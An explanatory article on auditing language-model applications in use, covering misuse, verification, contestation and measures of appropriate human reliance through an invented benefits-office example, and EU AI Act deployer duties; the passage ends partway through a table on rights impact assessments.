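# Auditing language-model applications where they are used: foreseeable misuse, and whether people can check, challenge or rightly rely on the output

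## What an audit of a language-model application examines

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a sequence of words. Because one model can summarise, translate, classify and answer questions, a few companies train the models and many other organisations build products on them. An application is one of these products, including the model, its instructions, the documents it draws on, the screen where people read its answers and the work they do with them. An application audit is a structured assessment of such a product in the setting where people use it. Auditors examine what the application is for, how people are likely to misuse it, and how its output affects those who read it or are the subject of decisions made with its help.

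Auditing is much older than software. An independent accountant examining a company's books, or a safety inspector examining its factories, gathers evidence, weighs it and reports to the people who need to know. Researchers began applying the idea to algorithms around 2014, at first to systems with a single task, such as ranking search results or sorting job applicants. A language model is harder to audit because the company that trains it cannot know most of the tasks that others will use it for.

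### Why a test of the model does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), which surveys current practice, describes audits of the models themselves as mostly capability tests of this sort, run under controlled conditions. The results describe the model, but how a product built on it behaves depends on choices that other people make later. Résumé screening shows how much those choices can matter.

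Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India. Each job had a baseline résumé with exactly the required qualifications, and variants that lacked some of these or added desirable extras. The researchers asked the models to judge the résumés in six ways, including a shortlist-or-reject decision, a score out of 100 and a comparison of two candidates. For a software engineering job, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications. But when they asked it for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted every version every time. An employer who used only the yes-or-no form would have missed a difference between applicants that showed up in the scores.

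When comparing two résumés, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues therefore treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configured system. No recruiter took part in the experiment, so it shows how much the configuration changes the output, but not what an employer's staff would have done with it.

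The same output can also be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. Advice to fast carries little risk for a healthy adult but a serious risk for someone with an ulcer or an eating disorder. To look for this effect in real use, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, 2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. A second language model rated the safety of the replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted 3 or below as high-risk. For the 5,657 conversations where the user had disclosed something relevant in an earlier chat, the second model rated the replies twice, once without that background and once with it.

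About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the background were rated high-risk with it, and the share was almost the same in all four countries (25.2 to 26.3%). Only 5.6 to 9.9% of those rated high-risk without the background became low-risk with it. Ratings changed most for fitness advice, which had seemed among the safest topics. A model produced these ratings, and nobody followed up what happened to the users. The model may also rate more strictly simply because it has just read a list of someone's illnesses, so the exact share deserves less weight than the direction of the change.

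The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that model tests generally fall short on misuse because the model lacks the information that separates a good use from a bad one. A phishing email is an ordinary email that links to a malicious page, and the model that drafts the text has no access to that page. It also cannot determine whether an essay question is homework. To block the bad uses, it would have to refuse to write emails and essays altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also exclude over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice from their argument, and accept that studying the model makes sense there.

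*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year, objects to the blanket claim, arguing that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. For reliance, at least, evidence about both the model and its setting is relevant, because a model test can show how often answers are wrong, and a workplace study is needed to show how many of those wrong answers people catch.

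Engineers in older fields routinely assess a system for the setting where it will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a self-driving car for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on what a model might do in any setting.

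### A benefits office, and the four roles

In an invented example, a city benefits office gives its caseworkers an assistant built on a language model. For each claim, the assistant summarises the rules that apply and drafts a recommendation to grant or refuse it. A caseworker reads the draft and decides.

The office is fictional, but tools of this kind are real. Magesh, Martin and colleagues ran a randomised trial of generative AI in benefits decisions (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, 2026). Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a chatbot that helps American caseworkers with the rules of programmes such as Medicaid and was piloted for 14 weeks in Los Angeles. In Britain, a proposal for a casework assistant at the Department for Work and Pensions beat 251 other entries to win a government competition (Horton, *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service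 innovation challenge*, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists an application for a public benefit as one of two examples of decisions where AI can make unfair treatment hard to detect.

Four parties matter to an audit of the invented office. The provider is the company that developed and supplies the model. The deployer is the office, which uses the assistant under its own authority for its own purpose. The users are the caseworkers, who read the output and act on it. The affected persons are the claimants, who are subject to decisions made with the assistant's help and may never see the assistant or know that it exists. With a public chatbot, the user is often also the affected person, as when a patient asks about her own symptoms.

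"Provider" and "deployer" are also legal terms in the EU AI Act, under which one organisation can hold both roles. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider can be a body that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, which includes supplying it "for own use". If the office's own technical staff build the assistant on a purchased model, the office is both provider and deployer of the assistant, while the company remains the provider of the underlying model. *Recital 83* adds that an organisation with more than one role carries the duties of each.

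In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a private-sector example of a deployer, the payments company Klarna, whose customer assistant runs on OpenAI's models. They note that a deployer that heavily modifies a model may also become a provider, and they argue that deployers should evaluate their own systems because deployers are closer to users.

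### The three-layered proposal

In 2023 Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi proposed dividing the audit of language models into three layers. A governance audit covers the provider's procedures, incentives, quality management and records of how it built and tested the model. A model audit covers the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a task. Model auditors would measure at least its performance, robustness to unexpected input, resistance to leaking training data, and truthfulness. An application audit examines whether a product built on the model has a legal purpose and what effects the product has over time.

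Each layer produces something the others need. Governance auditors get the provider to state which uses it intends and which it forbids, and model auditors document what the model does badly. Application auditors check whether the product's designers heeded both documents. The provider receives the application auditors' records of what the product did in use, and should use them to improve the model and correct its documentation. Governance auditors check that the provider has a procedure for doing so.

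Suppose a model audit finds that the model used in the benefits office often miscounts the time between two dates. An application auditor would then ask what the office has done about claims that depend on length of residence. If caseworkers keep finding wrong dates in the drafts, their record of the errors should reach the provider.

The application layer has two components. In the first, the functionality audit, auditors check whether the application's purpose is lawful and ethical in itself, judged by the law, sector standards and any code the organisation has adopted. If it is not, the product should not be on the market, however well the model performs. Auditors also check whether the purpose fits the uses the provider intends and the limits documented in the model audit. This second check is meant to catch developers who overstate what their product can do. The benefits office might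 be legally allowed to use software in its decisions and still fail this check if the provider's terms ruled out decisions on eligibility for public benefits.

In the impact audit, auditors then set aside the application's purpose and consider only how its outputs affect people, groups and the environment. They can do part of this work before release by running the application in a sandbox, a test environment that imitates the real one, or by working through plausible scenarios where a realistic test is impossible. The office could run a few hundred closed claims through the assistant and compare its drafts with the decisions experienced staff made.

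The rest of the impact audit takes place after release, because an application and its surroundings change each other in ways that a sandbox cannot reproduce. For example, caseworkers may read drafts carefully in the first week but hardly read them by the tenth. Auditors can review samples of output at intervals, or the deployer can run a monitoring program that raises an alarm when outputs fall outside set limits. If the effects are unacceptable, the deployer must redesign the application or withdraw it.

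Application auditors need less access than governance auditors, who have to see internal documents and talk to staff, or model auditors, who have to work on the model's parameters, the numbers set in training. Under the proposal, "black-box" access is largely sufficient for an application audit. The auditor submits inputs, reads outputs and consults the public claims and user instructions. The office could therefore commission an audit without asking the provider for access to the model's internals. But black-box access covers only the technical side. To learn how wrong drafts affected claimants, an auditor also needs case files and time with caseworkers, which only the office can grant.

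Mökander and his co-authors would require every provider to undergo governance and model audits, but advise using application audits more selectively. That seems sensible, because there are many products and most could do little harm. The EU AI Act is also selective, requiring only certain deployers of high-risk systems to write an impact assessment before first use. Mökander and his co-authors want at least a summary of each application audit published, so that companies have a reason to correct faults and regulators have something to act on. They call for independent auditors but do not specify who the auditors should be.

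This proposal is based on audit practice in other industries and the known risks of language models. It includes no comparison showing that audited applications did less harm than unaudited ones, and its authors acknowledge that its success depends on institutions that did not exist when it was written.

### Misuse, verification, contestation and reliance

For the benefits office, the audit examines how people can be expected to misuse the assistant, and whether they can check its output, challenge it, or rely on it only when reliance is warranted.

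Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely, and it can happen without ill will. Under the AI Act, the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation define the intended purpose. For example, if the manual tells caseworkers to read the claimant's file before they open the draft, it is foreseeable that a caseworker with forty claims waiting will read only the draft.

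Verifying an output means checking it against another source. For example, when the assistant states the income limit for a household of three, the caseworker looks up the figure in the regulations. Verification can still fail if she consults last year's handbook and the assistant drew on the same edition, because both will give the same wrong figure.

Contestation means challenging an output, or a decision based on it, with a real chance of having it corrected. For example, a claimant who receives a refusal might object that the office has counted her adult son's wages as her own. She has contested the decision if an official with the power to change it looks at the case again, but has only complained if her letter goes to an inbox whose staff can do no more than apologise.

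Reliance means acting on an output, whereas trust is an attitude towards it. A caseworker who distrusts the assistant's drafts but signs a drafted refusal because she has no time to do anything else has still relied on the assistant. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. Following an incorrect output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Researchers have several formulas for measuring how often each occurs.

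An office can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. Its caseworkers might check every draft against the regulations, but if refused claimants have no way to object, any error the caseworkers miss will stand. Another office might handle appeals fairly and quickly while its caseworkers sign whatever the assistant drafts. Claimants who were wrongly refused would then get their money only if they appealed.

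## How to measure whether people rely on a model appropriately

The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, call this the traditional view. For each decision, an auditor needs to know what the model advised, what the person decided and what the right answer was.

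Suppose an auditor tries it on 200 closed claims at the invented benefits office, after a panel of senior staff has settled the right answer to each. The assistant's draft was right on 160 claims, and the caseworkers followed it on 145 of those. It was wrong on the other 40, and they followed it on 30 of those. The auditor might conclude that the caseworkers make good use of right drafts but usually fail to reject wrong ones.

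But nobody recorded what the caseworkers would have decided alone. If a caseworker has already decided to grant a claim when she opens a draft that recommends granting it, she counts as having followed the draft, although it changed nothing. And on some of the 30 claims where a wrong draft went through, the caseworker would have made the same mistake without the assistant. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also see an ethical difference between someone whom the advice led away from a right answer and someone who would have been wrong anyway.

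### Starting from the unaided judgement

Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. They then calculate two rates, using only the cases where the advice contradicted the first decision.

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the model's advice, out of those where their first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their first judgement, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell right advice from wrong would score 1 on both.

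The table sorts the office's 200 claims this way, assuming the caseworkers never changed their minds when the draft agreed with them.

| First judgement | Draft | Final decision | Claims | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 110 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 35 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
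| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | Over-reliance | Not counted |

Relative AI reliance is 35 out of 50, or 0.70, and relative self-reliance is 10 out of 25, or 0.40. Caseworkers followed 91% of correct drafts by the traditional count, but most of those drafts only confirmed what they already thought. When they were wrong at first and the draft was correct, they switched to the correct answer 70% of the time.

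Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases of agreement because, when all three answers are the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on her own judgment. That is reasonable for measuring behaviour, but it leaves out the 15 claims where the caseworker and the draft made the same mistake. Those claimants received wrong decisions, and seeing the same answer in the draft may have made the caseworker less likely to reconsider. An audit should report the number of these shared mistakes alongside the two rates.

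An office cannot calculate either rate from its ordinary records, because a caseworker who opens the draft first doesn't record her unaided judgement. The auditor has to set up an exercise in which caseworkers decide closed claims alone, then see the drafts and revise. Even then, only 25 of the 200 claims combined a right first judgement with a wrong draft, so the 95% confidence interval around the rate of 0.40 runs from about 0.23 to 0.59. A better model would provide even fewer wrong drafts to study, about four in the same 200 claims at a 2% error rate. The auditor could plant errors in the drafts, as *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests for controlled studies. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own.

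### Better than the caseworkers, worse than the model

The caseworkers were right on 135 of the 200 claims (67.5%) when working alone and on 77.5% when using the drafts. The drafts themselves were right on 80%. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either the unaided caseworker or the draft had it would have been right on 92.5%.

The assistant improved the caseworkers' decisions by ten percentage points, but the office would have done better still by signing every draft unread. That would have corrected the 15 claims where a caseworker rejected a right draft, at the expense of the 10 where she rightly overruled a wrong one. Comparing only assisted with unassisted work would have shown the improvement but not that accepting every draft would have produced better results.

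In general, people improve on a model only if the wrong answers they correct outnumber the right ones they overturn. The caseworkers overturned 15 right drafts, so to improve on the model they would have needed to keep their own answer on more than 15 of the 25 claims where they were right and the draft was wrong, which is a relative self-reliance above 0.60. This threshold depends on the mix of cases as well as on behaviour. If the 50 and the 25 in the example were swapped and the caseworkers behaved as before, they would score about 74%, compared with 80% alone. The two rates are therefore hard to interpret without the counts behind them.

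Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the model together do better than either alone. Neither the office nor the participants in the researchers' own experiment, who tried to spot fake hotel reviews, met that standard.

The office may still be right to keep its caseworkers, because the percentage of right decisions gives every error the same weight, and wrongly refusing someone rent money may be much worse than wrongly granting it. Suppose a wrong refusal does twice the harm of a wrong grant, the 10 drafts the caseworkers overruled were all wrong refusals, and the 15 claims they spoiled all ended as wrong grants. Then the caseworkers prevented more harm than they caused. An auditor therefore has to find out which errors people catch, as well as how many.

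### Separating how often people follow advice from when they follow it

The office's figures also illustrate a contradiction that *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds in the traditional definition. Caseworkers with drafts did worse than the drafts alone, which suggests that they under-relied on the drafts and should have followed them more often. But of their 45 wrong decisions, 30 came from accepting a wrong draft and only 15 from rejecting a right one, which suggests over-reliance. A manager could therefore use the same data to justify either encouraging or discouraging use of the drafts.

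Guo and colleagues trace the contradiction to a definition that combines two problems. A person may misjudge how often the model is right, and so follow it too often or too rarely overall. Or they may follow it at a sensible rate but on the wrong occasions. Telling people the model's accuracy might fix the first problem. It would help less when someone can't tell which drafts are bad. That person may need a better display of the evidence or a stronger reason to study it.

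The traditional definition also judges every decision by how it turned out. If drafts on simple housing claims are right 95% of the time and a caseworker alone is right 70% of the time, following the draft is sensible unless something in the file suggests it is wrong. Yet a caseworker who follows the draft on the one claim in twenty where it is wrong would still count as over-relying on it. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld with distinguishing this "outcome-graded" reliance from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on who was more likely to be right given what the person could know at the time.

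Their own framework is strategy-graded and comes from statistical decision theory, the study of the best choice under uncertainty. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the model's answer. At the office this is 50 out of 75, or 67%. They compare the actual result with that of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how likely the person and the model each are to be right and always chooses the answer more likely to be right.

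- The rational baseline is her score if she must choose one of them in advance and follow that one throughout. At the office she would choose the model and score 80%.
- The rational benchmark is her score if she can also look at each case before choosing.
- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best score she could reach while following the model exactly as often as the real people did.

The drop from the rational benchmark to the mis-reliant benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the model at the wrong rate. The remaining drop to the actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline to compare studies, but percentage points are easier to follow here.

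If it were possible to tell perfectly when the model was right, the benchmark would be 92.5%. The ideal decision-maker would follow the model in the 50 disagreements where it was right. The caseworkers also followed it in 50 disagreements, so their rate of reliance matched the ideal. All 15 points of loss came from which disagreements they chose, and telling them to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would not have fixed that.

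In practice, however, caseworkers can't learn everything from a file, and the benchmark depends on what they can learn. Suppose the only useful clue is whether the draft mentions every document the claimant sent in. In 45 of the 75 disagreements the draft is complete, and the model is right in 40 of those. In the other 30 the draft omits something, and the model is right in only 10. The ideal decision-maker would follow the model on the 45 complete drafts, overrule it on the rest and score 85%. By this standard, the caseworkers followed the model slightly too often, at 67% against an ideal 60%. This lowered their score by less than one point, while poor discrimination lowered it by nearly seven. If the files held no useful clue, the best policy would be to follow the model in every disagreement, so the same 67% would count as under-reliance. An auditor therefore needs to know what the caseworkers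 could see before she calls a rate of reliance too high or too low.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with a model's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Participants followed the model more often than was ideal, but correcting the rate alone would have gained them very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the model on the wrong questions. The main calculation assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows how each observed case turned out, and this demanding benchmark makes the discrimination loss look larger. The conclusions held when Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a coarser benchmark.

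In another of the three experiments, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the model's followed the model at a rate closer to the ideal than those who saw its prediction from the start. An audit exercise in which caseworkers decide first may therefore make reliance look better than it is in ordinary work, where they see the model's draft from the start.

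The framework covers only cases where a person chooses between their own answer and the model's, so it does not fit a caseworker who corrects one figure in a draft and arrives at an amount that neither she nor the assistant had proposed.

### When a check is worth its cost

Discrimination usually takes work: opening the file, looking up the rule, redoing the sum. Whether that work pays depends on a simple condition:

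chance that the draft is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

The assistant's drafts are wrong 20% of the time. Suppose a check finds six errors in ten, each corrected error saves $400, and the check takes ten minutes of a caseworker's time at $40 an hour, or $6.67. The expected gain from checking a draft is 0.20 × 0.6 × $400 = $48, so checking is worthwhile. If the provider supplies a better model that is wrong only 2% of the time, the gain drops to $4.80, less than the check costs. A caseworker who then stops checking is behaving reasonably by this measure, even though she will sometimes sign a wrong draft. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 2.8%.

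In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a formula with the same structure, but they also subtract the cost of redoing the work and allow for the chance that the person gets it wrong too. At the office, caseworkers working alone were right on only 25 of the 40 claims where the draft was wrong. If redoing a claim costs $20, finding an error is worth 0.625 × $400 − $20 = $230, the expected gain from a check falls to $27.60, and the break-even error rate rises to 4.8%.

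Some evidence suggests that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the benefit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) found that people over-relied less when a bonus made right answers more valuable, and concluded that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". When someone signs a wrong draft, automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation with too little scrutiny, is therefore only one possible explanation. The person may instead have judged, perhaps correctly, that checking was not worth the time.

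*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which each further minute is less likely to find an error. A worker who knows the model's error rate checks until another minute is no longer worth her time. With a better model she stops sooner, and the same share of her finished work still contains an error. This holds until the model is so good that checking is not worth her time at all. If the office works the same way, an upgrade might shorten the queue without reducing the number of wrongful refusals.

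Lijo also calculates the time lost by misjudging the model, for a task where an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to deal with if missed. A worker who thinks the model is ten times more reliable than it is appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes. These are predictions from a formula, not observations of people, but they favour trusting the model too little over trusting it too much.

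The office would also have difficulty knowing the error rate. By the rule Lijo uses, it would need to audit 107 drafts in a row without finding an error before it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.8%. A model with a true error rate of 2% would produce such a run only about one time in nine. The office would probably need a larger sample that allows for a few errors, and it would have to check every draft in that sample before deciding whether it could stop checking.

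*The Checking Problem* (2026) uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that, if the effort of checking limits what regulated firms can use, buyers should ask less about accuracy and more about whether the system can flag its own mistakes and whether a reader can trace its citations. It expects a tool to be worth using even under full review where checking takes much less effort than doing the work, as when someone copies fields from a form. It expects no such gain in work that depends on judgement, where checking an answer takes nearly as long as reaching one. Reading a date of birth off a passport looks like the first kind of work, and deciding whether a couple live as one household looks like the second.

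### Where the cost calculation misleads

The condition does not specify whose loss to count. The $400 might be what a wrong decision costs the office in appeals and back payments, and the caseworker bears almost none of that. If an error costs her the equivalent of $20 in trouble, her expected gain from a check is $2.40 even when one draft in five is wrong, so she has no selfish reason to spend $6.67 worth of effort on it. The claimant, who might be evicted, may lose far more than the office. At $5,000 per wrong decision, a check is worth $60 even with the better model, so whether it is reasonable to stop checking depends on whether the calculation includes the claimant's loss.

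Huang and colleagues base their theory on this mismatch between worker and institution. They show that a model can lower the value of someone's work to her employer even if she is perfectly rational and unbiased, because she benefits from the time saved while most of the harm from errors falls on others. A more capable model can make this worse, because it can lead people who are poor at checking to hand over work they used to do well themselves. They also find that small differences in ability can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. Someone slightly better at checking may switch from doing the task by hand to delegating it and checking the result, while someone who is poor at checking and slightly slower at the task may switch to approving the model's output unchecked. One remedy they examine is to reward checking that the employer can observe, which encourages more people to check but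 helps some much more than others.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the theory with records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. With a model's help, the clinician took a third less time but agreed with the experts on 15 cases instead of 17. A difference of two cases is too small to support a conclusion, and they present the exercise as a way of fitting the formula to data, not as a test of it.

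The calculation also treats the chance of finding an error as fixed, but a caseworker who stops working through the rules herself may gradually lose the ability to notice when a draft has them wrong. If her chance of finding an error fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the break-even error rate would double to about 5.6%, and the condition for checking would be harder to meet. Skipping checks could therefore make it easier to justify skipping more. Ibrahim and colleagues argue, without measuring the loss, that language models threaten a wider range of skills than calculators did, because people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, and because the models are not yet reliable enough for people to do without those skills.

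Finally, a check helps little if it fails on the same cases as the model. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) simulates several model "workers" that vote on an answer and a model "verifier" that can check the result. In one condition, the workers shared a failure on a tenth of cases, and the verifier was always wrong on those cases too. The error rate was 11.80% when the verifier checked everything and 11.57% when it checked nothing. No people took part, but the same arithmetic applies to a caseworker and an assistant that both depend on an outdated handbook. The rate at which she catches the assistant's other errors would not show whether she can catch those caused by the handbook.

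Average error rates can mislead in a similar way. A model that is wrong on 2% of all claims might be wrong on a quarter of those from self-employed people, if such claims are rare enough. Checking one of their claims would be worth $60 by the original $400 figure, while checking most others would be a waste of time. The office should do the calculation separately for each type of claim.

### What researchers measure in practice

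*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 peer-reviewed experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, selected from 729 search results and published between 2018 and 2025. The review excluded studies that only counted how often people agreed with a model, so these 22 experiments probably measure reliance more carefully than research on the subject as a whole.

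Ten studies took the traditional view and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Two used a third approach, the "dominance" view, which measures whether the technology led people to better or worse decisions and also classifies the cases where person and model agreed. Plain accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 studies. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. This imbalance could make caution look better than it is, because a tool that people ignore scores well on over-reliance. Ten studies reported relative AI reliance, and nine reported relative self-reliance.

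Eight studies each used the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of final decisions that match the system's, and the switch fraction as the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. At the benefits office these would be 87.5% and 67%. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right, so caseworkers could produce the same figures by switching only when the system was wrong.

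Even a score that takes account of whether advice is right can rise without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. This happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) offers a simple check, which is to divide the rate at which people switch to right advice by the rate at which they switch to wrong advice. A result of 1 means that they follow both equally often. The caseworkers' result is 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.17, which could easily differ from 1 by chance with so few claims.

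Twenty of the 22 studies in the review recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise, and seven used a simulated AI system. This limits what an employer can infer about trained staff, who know the rules better but may have forty claims waiting. Raees and Papangelis found little work on how reliance changes with repeated use, on loss of skill, or on situations where people can contest or alter the advice. They also found that most measures assume the task has a fixed right answer and the person either accepts or rejects the advice, and that researchers have barely begun to adapt these measures to generative AI.

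Ibrahim and colleagues explain why that adaptation is difficult. A language model may produce three paragraphs of which two are right, and a user may question it for ten minutes before deciding. A caseworker could reject the assistant's recommendation and still copy its wrong income limit into her letter. An auditor who counted only the recommendation would record that she had relied on her own judgment.

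They propose measuring how much of the model's text survives into the final version, how its influence builds up over a conversation, and how often people click through to the sources. For advice with no single right answer, they would look at whether users reached their goals, in some cases days or weeks later. All of these measures need interpretation. A caseworker who leaves a draft unchanged may have checked every line and found nothing wrong, so the amount of surviving text shows reliance but not whether it was appropriate. Clicks on sources show that someone tried to verify the output, but the check can fail. The office would learn most from a record that combined these measures, showing which drafts contained an error, for which of those the caseworker opened the file to check, and what she sent to the claimant.

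## Written impact assessments and what deployers say about them

Before a benefits office has any drafts from its assistant to measure, it can write an impact assessment, which describes how it plans to use the assistant, whom the plan might harm, and who is supposed to catch the errors. The EU AI Act will require some deployers to write one and places other duties on a larger group, but many organisations that use language models are in neither group.

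### Which deployers the EU rules cover

Most of the Act's duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions on public benefits. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. A language model is not high-risk in itself, and neither is a chatbot that tells a shop's customers when their parcels will arrive.

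A system whose use is on the list can still be exempt if the provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for someone else's assessment. The provider has to document that judgement and enter the system in an EU database. The benefits office's assistant recommends an outcome on each claim, which is hard to describe as only preparing material, though its supplier might want to use the exemption because a caseworker makes every decision.

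The duty to write a fundamental rights impact assessment is narrower still. Article 27, reproduced in its current form in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may provide such services. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

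| Deployer and use | High-risk duties (Article 26) | Rights assessment (Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| City office, recommends decisions on benefit claims | Yes | Yes |
| Bank, scores individual loan applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Private manufacturer, ranks job applicants | Yes | No |
| Power company, safety component of the grid | Yes | No |
| Shop, answers questions about deliveries | No | No |

The manufacturer's exemption is striking, because a ranking can cost an applicant a job and she may never learn why.

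A deployer can also take on much heavier duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. If the benefits office bought an ordinary office chatbot and used it to recommend decisions on claims, the office would need a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The original provider would have to supply its documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A clause in the terms of use could therefore leave the office without the information it needs to fulfil its duties as a provider.

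### Instructions, overseers and logs

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules. For example, if the assistant keeps miscounting claimants' years of residence and the office has refused several people as a result, a memo telling caseworkers to take more care with dates might not be enough.

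Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 does not link this period to appeals, but an office whose claimants have a year to appeal would struggle to justify keeping logs for only six months. If it deleted them then, a claimant who appealed in the eighth month could no longer find out what the assistant had recommended.

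Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. The office need only tell a claimant that it uses such a system on her, and her right to an explanation comes from a separate article. A public authority must check that the system is registered in the EU database and may not use one that is not.

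Deployers may be badly prepared for this. An adviser to deployers, writing for IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports repeatedly seeing the same gaps in their evidence, starting with the belief that compliance is the vendor's job. This is one adviser's impression of clients who had sought help, so it cannot show how common the gaps are.

Overseers also depend on what the provider has built. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

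- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or override its output, and
- stop it safely.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, whereas no second person has to confirm the refusal of a benefit. There are exceptions for policing and border control where the law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate.

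Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, and a provider could partly meet that requirement with training material or an on-screen warning. But the caseworkers in the invented exercise would not have learned from a general warning which drafts to doubt. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, so trials are needed to find out whether oversight works.

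A weaker duty covers all AI systems, including ordinary chatbots. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support literacy, and added that nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reason was the burden on smaller businesses. The regulation did not change Article 26, so the people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

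### What a rights assessment has to contain

Article 27 lists six things a deployer must describe. For each, the table gives two invented answers for the benefits office, one that would fill the space on a form and one that somebody could later check against the facts.

| Required content | An answer that fills the space | An answer that someone could test |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | Caseworkers use the assistant to support decisions | Caseworkers read the file and enter a provisional decision before the draft appears |
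| Period and frequency of use | Daily | About 200 claims a week for a year, then a review |
| People and groups likely to be affected | Claimants | Claimants, including the 6% who are self-employed and have more complicated incomes |
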